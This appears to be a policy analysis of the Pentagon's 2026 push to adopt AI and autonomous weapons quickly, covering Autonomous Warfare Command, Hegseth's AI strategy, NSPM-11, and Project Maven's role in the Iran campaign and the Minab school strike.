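On 30 September 2026, before Congress had settled any of this, Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters for drones and robots that a four-star officer will lead. Combatant commands normally direct forces that the Army, Navy and other services have equipped, but this one would have some of a service's powers to buy equipment. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, quotes his reason: "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it."

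Senators had a similar idea first. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee included a four-star command for robot warfare in its authorisation bill, according to *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026). But support in the House is uncertain. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that Rogers has signalled doubts about the effort.

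Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs energy trader, runs the project to create the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a 30 November memo in which West and his deputy set the timetable. They gave themselves until 4 December to issue guidance to the forces and tell the services to create careers in robotics. They plan to consult Congress on the command's powers by 31 December and send the president their choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command is due to begin operating in a limited form by 1 October 2027.

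The January date falls just after Democrats take over the Senate, which must confirm four-star officers. A new combatant command of this kind also needs a law. If Congress does not pass one, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. But he cannot delegate money that Congress has not granted, and *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the command's start-up funds depend on the reconciliation bill, whose passage is doubtful.

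The command addresses one of Replicator's problems, the division of responsibility among several offices. Hegseth had already put the department's uncrewed systems under a single portfolio three months before he announced the command. But centralisation does not guarantee speed. As Steckler points out, one office has managed the F-35 fighter for the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps since 2001, and the programme has had more than a decade of delays and $250 billion in cost growth. Each reorganisation also takes up time that staff could spend buying and testing drones.

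At the October conference, Hegseth also asked officials to tell him which rules "can be signed away" without new legislation. Some rules mostly cause delay, but others require checks that show whether a drone works.

### Money, urgency and the eight barriers

The competitive argument is that the military needs more money and urgency to adopt AI quickly. Steckler identifies eight barriers that slow this adoption, and uses autonomous drones as his main example.

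| Barrier | Example or explanation |
|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-recognition models perform about 30 per cent worse on small onboard computers than in the laboratory |
| Cultural inertia | The Army kept pairing helicopters with an ageing drone for a decade |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two offices managed Replicator's Switchblades |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old surveillance drone |
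| Industrial challenges | American manufacturers depend on China for batteries and rare earths |
| Testing and evaluation | A robot helicopter flew within a year but needed six more years of work before its clearance for operations |
| Integration | New drones require changes in tactics, training, organisation and supply |
| Oversight | People must remain responsible for the use of force |

Money would help most with the industrial barrier, but even there it has limits. Ukraine and Russia make millions of drones a year from cheap Chinese parts, while the United States restricts Chinese parts in its weapons. One manufacturer told CNN that building drones in America was 100 times more expensive. One Ukrainian company pays its average worker $500 a month, while comparable Americans earn more than $5,000. Rivalry with China is the reason for buying so many drones, but it is also part of the reason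 they cost so much. New suppliers of motors and batteries would help, but they would take time to develop.

Technical progress also depends on data, which the Pentagon cannot simply buy. Waymo, the driverless-car company, has more than 500,000 hours of recorded driving from the places where it operates, and still uses remote staff to help its cars in difficult situations. No similar collection exists for battlefields, where an enemy will also try to deceive the software. Simpler forms of autonomy already work, with a human pilot still choosing the target. One Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for $300, and Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent.

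The Army's experience with the Shadow drone shows how funding can keep a failed idea going. From 2014 the Army paired the Shadow with Apache helicopters, mainly to help the pilots see more. It soon became clear that the pairing did not make units more effective, and some left their Shadows behind when they went to war. But officers had more to gain from reporting success than from admitting failure. In 2021 the Army named Steckler's own squadron its best aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the idea. The programme lasted until 2025 and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A larger budget would not have corrected the problem and might have prolonged the programme.

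Rushing development has sometimes delayed weapons. The THAAD missile-defence system failed tests for years after testing began in 1995, and its manufacturer, Lockheed, told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control had caused the failures. The Army did not field it until 2008. Steckler accepts that cheap drones need less testing than an advanced fighter, because soldiers can try them in the field and engineers can update them quickly. But he opposes cutting the Pentagon's testing capacity, partly because soldiers will not use systems they do not trust.

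The American programme to build the LUCAS attack drone succeeded quickly and with relatively little money. SpektreWorks, a company with possibly as few as fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract for the drone in summer 2025, and American forces were using it in combat against Iran less than a year later. The company had copied the design from Iran's own Shahed drone, so it did not have to invent a new weapon. It is unclear whether such a small company can produce LUCAS in very large numbers.

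GAO's July 2026 assessment helps explain why an existing design made such a difference. Nine programmes that entered the rapid middle-tier route with several immature technologies had made limited progress developing them. GAO also found that some large programmes were delaying intermediate steps without changing their promised delivery dates, so the average wait of more than 12 years will probably grow. GAO's evidence comes from the Pentagon's most expensive weapons, many far more complicated than a small drone. But the $54.6 billion request also covers systems that must work together under attack, which are much harder to develop than a copy of a Shahed.

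There is still a good argument for acting before a war. Steckler expects that a major war with China would remove many of the political and bureaucratic obstacles, but thinks the United States might then have too little time to build factories and retrain its forces. GAO shares some of this concern and warns that adversaries can exploit rapid innovation. Both views support preparing urgently, including by maturing technology and finding suppliers, more than they support buying a very large number of drones at once.

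The Pentagon responds that its reforms deal with the causes of delay. It has abolished the slow joint requirements process and given individual executives control over whole groups of related weapons. Steckler welcomes the simpler lines of responsibility but worries that companies will no longer know what minimum standards to meet. The Pentagon also lost about 8 per cent of its civilian workforce in 2025, and most of the weapons programmes GAO surveyed reported they were not replacing the acquisition staff who had left. Pentagon officials accepted GAO's latest recommendation on immature technology. They have accepted many similar ones since 2022 but have yet to carry them out in full.

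## The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth issued a six-page memorandum titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). He applied the competitive argument to everything the department does, from paperwork to air strikes, and told the armed forces to become "AI-first", meaning that staff should redesign their work around current AI instead of adding AI to existing methods. He also ordered the creation of a board to waive rules. The board already existed when he asked officials in October 2026 which rules they could waive.

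### From "race" to "speed wins"

Hegseth argued that because commercial AI is improving quickly, military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He said the armed forces should treat adoption rates and cycle time (roughly, how long an improvement takes to reach its users) as decisive. He described the United States as already ahead in integrating AI and wanted it to build on that lead. He named no rival and did not estimate the size of the lead or how fast anyone was closing it, although a classified annex may do so.

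"Speed wins" depends on premise 3, that extra speed will change a country's position relative to its rivals. That is true of a sprint, but armed forces adopt AI continually and can overtake one another more than once. An article in Lawfare traces the hurry to military planners' wider habit of preparing for the worst case when they are unsure what a technology can do, which makes early integration look essential.

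Hegseth's argument about learning was better. He wanted operators to try new tools, report problems within days and receive updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". A force that learns this quickly could overtake one that began with better technology. But people learn only if they find out when a tool was wrong, and testing is one of the main ways they do. Less testing could therefore slow the Pentagon's learning, even if it speeds up software releases.

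### Seven projects and a board to remove barriers

The strategy began with seven "pace-setting projects". Several use AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision.

| Project | Area | Purpose, in plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Fighting | Elite units and technology companies try out ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Fighting | Agents help to manage battles, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes |
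| Ender's Foundry | Fighting | Better simulations, to prepare for enemies that use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Making deterrence more active; the memorandum gives little detail |
| GenAI.mil | Office work | Commercial AI models for the department's three million personnel |
| Enterprise Agents | Office work | Agents for administrative work |

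Each project has a single leader, who reports monthly to senior officials. The leaders had six months, until 9 July, to arrange a first demonstration with their projects' intended users. The services and major commands had 30 days to choose at least three projects each to follow soon after these.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which tracks all this work, was renamed the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). President Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the Marine Corps had told its personnel to do so in October. The new term covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI, so it does not mean that the office has AI far more capable than people. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands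 as Super Intelligence Office* reports that the office's programmes continue unchanged.

Hegseth told the office to measure "deployment velocity" and cycle time for every project. It also had to measure each AI system's usage and "mission impact", and these figures would largely decide which systems kept their funding. According to a War Department news release on a speech he gave that January, the velocity measures would become benchmarks for programmes across the department. "Mission impact" could include accuracy, but he did not order the office to measure error rates. Managers ranked by speed have a reason to keep quiet about errors, much as Army officers did about the Shadow drone's failings.

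The Barrier Removal Board is part of Emil Michael's research and engineering office and meets monthly. It can waive "non-statutory" requirements, meaning rules not set by an act of Congress, and refer other obstacles upwards for a quick decision. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes security approval, testing and certification, contracting, hiring and limits on data sharing. The board cannot waive the law that bars full production of major weapons before operational testing, but it could waive much of the testing required of middle-tier and software programmes, because that requirement is largely Pentagon policy. Read literally, its power would also cover Directive 3000.09 and the legal review of weapons, although Hegseth named neither.

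WashingtonExec (2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, who noted that the strategy mentions no compensating controls, meaning safeguards to replace the rules that the board waives. Hegseth also wanted suppliers and the AI office to make the latest models available to forces within 30 days of public release, which Tillipman called "an extraordinary pace", and he made this a main criterion for future purchases. The order requires only that such speed be possible, so units need not switch models every month. But suppliers that want future contracts have a strong reason to meet the target.

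### Comparing the losses from delay and failure

Hegseth also told officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This is premise 5, that the added risk is smaller than the gain, applied to the whole department at once. The claim compares expected losses, which are possible losses multiplied by their probability. Whether it is true depends on what people use the software for.

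Suppose a new tool is ready and testing it would take three months. The Pentagon can field it now and test it in the meantime, or it can wait. Fielding it now is better if

v > e × m × h

- **v** is the gain each time someone uses the tool instead of the existing method.
- **e** is the share of uses with a serious error that testing would have led engineers to fix.
- **m** is the share of those errors that people miss.
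- **h** is the average harm from one missed error.

The number of uses and the length of the delay multiply both sides equally, so they drop out.

In one invented example, clerks use the tool to draft letters, and each draft saves 20 minutes of work. In another, a wartime headquarters uses it to propose targets. Faster strikes prevent some enemy attacks, which saves two soldiers' lives for every 1,000 proposals.

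| | Drafting letters | Proposing targets |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per use (v) | $20 | 0.002 lives |
| Serious errors (e) | 2% | 1% |
| Share that people miss (m) | 25% | 10% |
| Harm from each missed error (h) | $1,000 | 10 civilian deaths |
| Expected harm per use (e × m × h) | $5 | 0.01 deaths |
| Uses in three months | 300,000 | 3,000 |
| Loss from waiting | $6 million | 6 soldiers' lives |
| Loss from fielding now | $1.5 million | 30 civilian deaths |

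The clerks should get the tool now, because waiting does four times as much harm as the tool's errors, but the headquarters should wait, because early use would kill five civilians for every soldier it saved.

Both results could change with different figures. If the average missed error in a letter cost more than $4,000, the clerks should wait too. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) gives an example of office work that can have serious consequences, because a false figure in such a report could mislead the people who decide on funding. The headquarters should use the tool immediately if reviewers missed fewer than 2 per cent of its errors, or if faster strikes saved more than ten soldiers per 1,000 proposals. Someone who believes the slower side will lose the war expects large gains of this kind, but needs evidence that the tool would make that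 much difference.

The best time to test targeting software thoroughly is in peacetime. The headquarters would then use the tool only in exercises, so no soldiers would die because of a three-month wait for testing unless war broke out before the testing ended.

It is unclear whether Hegseth had such failures in mind. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean that a system pursues the goals its developers or users intend, but Hegseth used the phrase "imperfect alignment" once and did not define it. Elsewhere in the memorandum he used "aligned" to mean consistent with a policy, so he may have meant that projects should start before every office agrees. That would be a much more modest claim, since the usual harm would be duplicated or incompatible work.

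On either reading, he cited no incident, test result or estimate. The closest he came to evidence was saying that AI models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day". That is a fair reason to prefer new models to old ones, but it doesn't show how often either fails.

### Replacing a model every month

A new model may well be more reliable overall than the one it replaces, so keeping an older, tested model is not necessarily safer. But the new model can still be worse at a particular task, and nobody will know until someone tests it on that task or an error causes harm.

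*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) is the most detailed criticism of the strategy. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, but the two accept that many of the barriers should have been removed long ago. They mainly object that the Pentagon relies on suppliers' own benchmarks and cannot independently evaluate general-purpose models on the scale it needs. Eight suppliers now serve its most highly classified networks. If each released a new model every three months, testers would receive one about every eleven days.

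Testers also lack a standard method, and officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told auditors that well-defined, universal tests do not exist because AI services are so varied and complex. Kane and Chaudhry cite high rates of invented answers, but their figures come from a 2025 benchmark and are a poor guide to the models the Pentagon uses now. Any published error rate goes out of date when suppliers replace their models quickly. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, therefore runs the same set of tests on leading models over time. The Pentagon could do this with its own tasks, and keep the test data from suppliers so that they cannot train on it.

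Even a better model can disrupt work people built on its predecessor. Pentagon personnel had created 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil by April 2026 (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). A new model may interpret an agent's instructions differently, and the person who wrote them may have moved to another post.

Frequent changes also make it harder for people to judge when to trust a system. An analyst who has used one model for a year may know that it confuses two kinds of radar, but that helps little if the next model makes different mistakes. Fluent, precise answers encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept what a system produces. *From Reliability to Fit* (2026) describes how AI command systems take over sorting data and suggesting explanations so staff can concentrate on interpretation. This also gives them less chance to notice when the system has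 left something out.

Patriot air-defence batteries caused such a disaster in Iraq in 2003, when they shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry write that the largely automatic system had conditioned its operators to trust it, and that they could not question its output when its assumptions no longer held. This happened even though the Patriot had a narrow task and had been tested for decades.

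Security approval is another difficulty. Before software can run on a military network, a senior official must accept its cybersecurity risk and issue an "authorization to operate". According to *Outpaced*, a CSET study by Carroll (2026), this official assesses the software together with its users and mission, so the same software may need a separate approval for another mission. The official answers for security breaches but not for delays, so has good reason to be slow. Approval can take 12 to 18 months, according to Kane and Chaudhry, who also cite a 2026 survey in which no Pentagon decision-maker reported a time under six months. Such estimates are rough because Carroll looked for official records of approval times and found none.

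That process is too long for a new model to go through it every month. Hegseth's answer was to have offices accept one another's approvals. Kane and Chaudhry would go further by making provisional security approval standard for software that changes often, followed by continuous monitoring. But they would not relax the separate check on whether the model does its job. A model that is secure against hackers can still identify the wrong building. Hegseth listed both checks as blockers.

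His orders on data add another risk. Any office that refuses the AI office's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports a hypothetical example of the risk from Garrett Lee of Broadcom, which sells security software. An AI system that can read maintenance schedules, supply records and deployment plans could work out which units will be least ready to fight in the next 60 days, although no single document contains that assessment.

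### What delay costs

Supporters of speed can also cite a former intelligence officer who told Carroll that a group of civilians had died because of faulty software, while fixes for known problems waited for security approval. The story comes from one person, and Carroll gives no details that others could check. But it shows that a security check can keep dangerous software in use, and the comparison of expected losses has to include that harm from delay.

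Slow approval also leaves staff with obsolete tools. At the conference Harper covered, James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said that about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office, mostly "homebrew" models from military laboratories. Better tools can save a great deal of time. According to MeriTalk, one agent that a Pentagon team built alongside soldiers cut a cyber-security task from 100 hours to 15, and another cut a reporting task from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. These figures come from the team's leader and do not cover the quality of the results.

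The Council on Foreign Relations article *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* adds that the Pentagon often delays the wider use of AI, sometimes because of worries about its military uses, and argues that these worries overlook existing rules on human oversight and accountability. That argument is good if the rules remain in force, but it weakens each time the board waives one.

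People who lack an approved tool may also use an unapproved one and give it sensitive information. There is little public evidence of this inside the Pentagon, but MeriTalk reports that human resources staff at a hospitality company uploaded confidential records through WhatsApp after the app added an AI feature. The case supports providing safe official tools quickly, but it also suggests caution about fast updates, because the risk came from a new feature in an existing app.

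Setting requirements by type of use would avoid some of these problems. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The 30-Day problem* describes how the European Union's AI Act lets low-risk applications go ahead quickly once they meet basic standards, while high-risk ones face strict checks. The Act does not cover military systems, but the Pentagon could apply the same principle, giving clerks new models within days while holding back targeting software for testing.

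### Results by late 2026

GenAI.mil is the strategy's clearest success, although the Pentagon launched it in December 2025, a month before Hegseth signed the memorandum. By September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's three million personnel had used it, and Mazol estimated that half a million did so nearly every day. Most of the growth came before July, at the start of which Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported nearly the same total. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher figure the day after Harper's article. Weekly users cannot outnumber total users, so officials were presumably counting different things.

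These numbers show that people want the tool, but they don't measure how much better people work with it. They also come from office work, where the case for speed is strongest, and are weak evidence of whether targeting software is ready.

The Pentagon seems far from meeting the 30-day target for new suppliers. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* reports that ChatGPT joined the platform on 31 August 2026 under an agreement from 2025, so the process took at least eight months. Updating a model from an existing supplier should be quicker. A lack of computing power may soon limit the Pentagon's use of AI more than paperwork does. Cameron Stanley, who runs the AI office, told the September conference that the spread of AI into everything "scares me", because neither the Pentagon nor industry had enough capacity.

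Kane and Chaudhry are too sweeping when they say that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for first demonstrations and had made no statement about the projects' status by mid-August. GenAI.mil already had more than a million users, and the AI office had chosen 25 companies for a Swarm Forge trial in Florida on 22–26 June (Jamison, 2026, *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*). The criticism fits Agent Network better. Officials unveiled that project only on 25 June, two weeks before the deadline, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. They promised rigorous testing and said humans would make decisions on targets, but the launch did not count as a demonstration.

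On 1 May, after a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use, the Pentagon raised the number of companies whose frontier models it allows on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. By September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work away from Anthropic within weeks, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Having eight suppliers protects the Pentagon if one fails or withdraws, but it also gives testers many more models to examine.

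The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), published in April, examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including four by the Pentagon. The sample is too small to represent all federal purchases, but officials at every agency reported the same six difficulties: finding technical experts, securing rights to data, buying quickly, writing clear requirements, testing, and predicting costs.

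Two Pentagon procurement cases illustrate the choice between speed and care. In the first, officials initially funded Maven, which analyses images to find possible targets, without well-defined requirements because they wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. They then found they could not hold suppliers to weekly deliveries, and began adding performance measures to later contracts. In the second, a supplier offered the Army targeting software for a new combat vehicle at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. The Army refused and looked for cheaper terms.

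Hegseth had told the Pentagon to "weaponize learning speed", but GAO also found that the department did not systematically record lessons from its AI purchases, because no policy required it to. Pentagon officials agreed to change the policy.

### Faster adoption and assurance in NSPM-11

President Trump extended the push for speed to all national security agencies on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced a Biden-era memorandum and has four "pillars": adoption, adaptation of commercial technology, assurance and accountability. The adoption pillar requires agencies to make the most advanced models widely available "without delay". The assurance pillar requires them to ensure that AI has four qualities, which the memorandum defines more carefully than Hegseth defined alignment.

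| Quality | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Reliability | The system performs as required, without failure, in given conditions |
| Robustness | It keeps up its performance in varied conditions, including unintended ones |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour towards chosen objectives |
| Controllability | People can monitor it and correct it |

Steerability is close to what researchers mean by alignment, so a model that fell short of alignment would fail a requirement of Trump's policy. But on one reading of his January memorandum, Hegseth told officials to tolerate such a model.

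Trump gave agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to revise their purchasing so that they could adopt the newest models quickly. By the same date, named officials had to draft a joint strategy for managing AI risks and submit standard testing methods. A plan for more computing power, including an AI test range, was due in 90 days. Trump also ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09 and an end to contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy.

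Kane and Chaudhry object that Trump provided no money for assurance and made no office responsible for it. They are right about the money, and the test range depends on future funding from Congress. They are only partly right about responsibility, because the defence secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, shares the task of writing the test methods with the director of national intelligence. But nobody is responsible for running the tests across all agencies, and the Pentagon's Responsible AI staff, who do some of this work, have lost people. Kane and Chaudhry also attribute the 30-day rule to NSPM-11, but it comes from Hegseth's memorandum and does not appear in the public text of NSPM-11.

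Commentators disagree about which half of the policy will matter. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. A harsher assessment from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dismisses the passages on constitutional rights and privacy as "lip service".

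Two former officials took more favourable views in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Vinh Nguyen, once the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, argued that speed and safeguards are both necessary. Because the government depends on models it did not build, he said, it must develop its own ways to check them, and he wanted Congress to fund independent evaluation. Michael Horowitz, who developed the theory of adoption capacity and helped make Pentagon policy under Biden, found more continuity than change. He welcomed the rule that commanders remain responsible for how their forces use AI, but questioned whether an administration that resists limits on its own power would enforce limits on its AI.

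Chinese analysts also read these documents. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) appeared less than three weeks after Trump signed NSPM-11 and presents the memorandum as an instruction to the American military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. If Chinese planners read it the same way, they can cite it as a reason to hurry, and American promises about testing will do little to reassure them.

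Congress had already authorised three bodies that could do some of the checking: a protected environment for testing AI, a team drawn from several offices to evaluate models, and a committee to settle who is accountable for oversight. Kane and Chaudhry found that by August 2026 the Pentagon had set up none of the three, though the deadline for each had passed.

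## Project Maven, from the 2017 pilot to the 2026 Iran campaign

The Pentagon tried buying AI quickly almost nine years before Hegseth's strategy, and the result is now its main targeting software. In April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, set up a small team later known as Project Maven. His founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), called for faster use of AI "to maintain advantages over increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". He named no rival and did not claim that one was ahead. Although the memo cited competition, the team's first task was to help analysts search drone video for the war against Islamic State, which was not a competitor in AI.

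At the time, the Pentagon's clearest gap in AI was with American companies. Allen (2017), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described a military that lagged far behind commercial AI and had people counting cars on screens. China published its national AI strategy three months after Work's memo. There was therefore little evidence for premise 1, that a rival was close or ahead, but the Pentagon had good reason to catch up with American industry whatever China did.

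### A short route to first use

Outside experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow, data-heavy task in which occasional mistakes would not cost lives. Counting vehicles and people in drone video met that description. Work told the team to add software to existing systems in 90-day stages. Its leader, Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, hoped each analyst would eventually get two or three times as much done. The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* quotes him as saying "We are in an AI arms race", although the competitors he then mentioned were internet companies.

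None of the team's six founding members was an AI expert, so they looked for partners in industry and universities. People labelled more than 150,000 images by hand to train the software. Developers gave early versions to analysts who knew drone video well, and the analysts soon told them when something wasn't working. The first algorithms went into use in early December, just over six months after the project started. The project cost about $70 million. Premise 3 held here, because speed produced a usable tool. It helped that errors did little harm, since an analyst could check a wrong label against the video and ignore it.

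Work's memo gave lawyers a clearer role than testers. Work gave the general counsel's office a seat on the steering group, but he did not name the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation as a member and only sent that office a copy of the memo.

Allen admired the project but warned that the stakes would rise. The same footage could help officers decide whether a person was taking part in the fighting and could therefore be attacked. Cukor had said that AI would "not be selecting a target" in combat any time soon.

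### The Google protest and the five principles

Google was an early supplier to Maven, and many of its staff learned this from the press in March 2018. *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (Klare, 2019) reports that about 4,000 of them signed a petition against the work. They wanted Google to cancel the project and adopt a clear policy on such work. In May 2018, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) reported that some had resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised never to develop AI for weapons.

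After Google withdrew, the work continued with the data company Palantir as the main industry partner. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which Allen co-wrote for the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025. Google has since made a new AI agreement with the Pentagon, and *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) finds that the company's staff now seem to have little leverage.

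The protest had more effect on policy. Klare explains that Pentagon leaders needed Silicon Valley's engineers and feared more resistance from them. In 2018 the defence secretary, Jim Mattis, asked the Defense Innovation Board to propose ethical principles for AI. The board, a group of outside advisers led by Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, consulted more than 100 experts over 15 months and tried out the principles in a classified exercise.

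The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* also makes the competitive argument, citing China's promise to lead the world in AI by 2030 and Russia's tests of AI in combat. It describes keeping a technological advantage over such rivals as a duty to the American people and their allies. Principles that reassured engineers would help the Pentagon compete.

Mattis's successor, Mark Esper, adopted a revised version in February 2020. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* gives the full text of the principles, which apply to both combat and office work.

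| Principle | What the Pentagon promised |
|---|---|
| Responsible | Personnel will use appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI |
| Equitable | The department will take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias |
| Traceable | Relevant personnel will understand the technology and how it works, with methods and data that others can audit |
| Reliable | Each system will have explicit, well-defined uses, and testing will cover those uses throughout its life |
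| Governable | People will be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, and engineers will design it to detect and avoid unintended consequences |

Esper's version is weaker than the Board's in three places. The Board wanted people to remain responsible for the outcomes of AI as well as its use, but Esper left out outcomes. The Board also wanted the department to avoid bias that would harm people, while Esper promised only to minimise bias. Some Board members had insisted on "human or automated" shutdown of systems that began to escalate a conflict, but Esper omitted that phrase and any mention of escalation.

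The principles set no deadlines, error rates or penalties. The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) objected that "appropriate" judgement could mean many things. The reliability principle is the most concrete, because an outsider could at least ask what a system's defined uses are and whether anyone has tested it for them. The Pentagon put its AI centre in charge of coordinating work on the principles.

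### From sensor data to a strike

Maven now covers several AI efforts, and the best known is Maven Smart System, a platform that Palantir builds. Its users see one map that combines information from many sensors and databases. CSIS describes how a target can pass through it:

1. The platform gathers data. Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, was drawing on 179 sources in 2024.
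2. Image-recognition models look for possible targets in video or satellite pictures and mark each with a yellow box.
3. Analysts check the labels and confirm or reject them.
4. A user selects a target. The software then lists aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, ranked by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. The user orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through the sensors.

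Planners can also load existing lists of sites from intelligence databases instead of using an image-recognition model to find them. Intelligence analysts, lawyers and commanders traditionally review targets before an attack. The software does not remove those reviews, but it puts many steps in one place. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving information between them by hand.

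Maven's language model came later. In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would offer Anthropic's Claude on classified networks. Before anyone orders a strike, analysts can ask such a model questions in ordinary English, have it look for patterns in thousands of detections, or ask it for possible courses of action. An unnamed intelligence official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. The Pentagon has since been replacing Claude because of its dispute with Anthropic.

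The best public evidence of efficiency comes from Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using the platform matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. CSIS maintains that the platform can speed up decisions without making the analysis less rigorous, but its figures cover speed and staff numbers, not errors.

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, the deputy defence secretary ordered that the platform become a permanent programme with its own place in the budget. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for the platform and the Joint Fires Network.

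### A thousand targets in a day

The United States began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'* quotes General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying the operation hit "more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours". Kane and Chaudhry also give a figure of about 1,000 for that day, but theirs is for targets that Centcom used Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise, so the two figures may not cover exactly the same sites.

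Stanley gave the total for the campaign, saying that Maven supported strikes on "13,000 targets in 38 days". Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* (2026), which reports his speech, describes the 13,000 as airstrikes, and Kane and Chaudhry describe them as strikes. The number of strikes may differ from the number of targets, since one target may need several strikes. Stanley's wording is plausible because his figure averages 342 targets a day, and Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day after the first three weeks.

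It is unclear how much of this was new. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, while Kane and Chaudhry say the pace was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Only the CSIS figure makes Maven look revolutionary, though both could be right if they are based on different comparisons.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is about 42 an hour, or one every 86 seconds. The average over the campaign was about 14 an hour. Many people can work at once, so each target could have had more than 86 seconds of attention. The time for each target is the number of reviewers on duty multiplied by the hours they work, divided by the number of targets. The number of reviewers is not public, so the table uses the two staff sizes from the Army comparison and an invented team of five lawyers. It assumes the reviewers work around the clock,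 do nothing else and review every target on the day of the strike.

| Reviewers on duty at any time | Staff time per target on the first day | Average over 38 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 84 minutes |
| 2,000 | 48 hours | 140 hours |

If an image analyst, a lawyer and a commander shared the 29 minutes equally, each would have less than ten. A small team can therefore keep up with the software only by looking at each target briefly. Reviewing targets in advance allows much more time. Caine said hundreds of the targets were preplanned. With two weeks to prepare, 20 people could spend nearly seven hours on each of 1,000 targets. The time planners had before the first bombs fell therefore matters more than the hourly rate of strikes.

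### The school at Minab

On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. That count comes from a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media reported 182 deaths. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, but walls separated it from the base by about 2017. A 2018 satellite picture shows painted walls and a football pitch.

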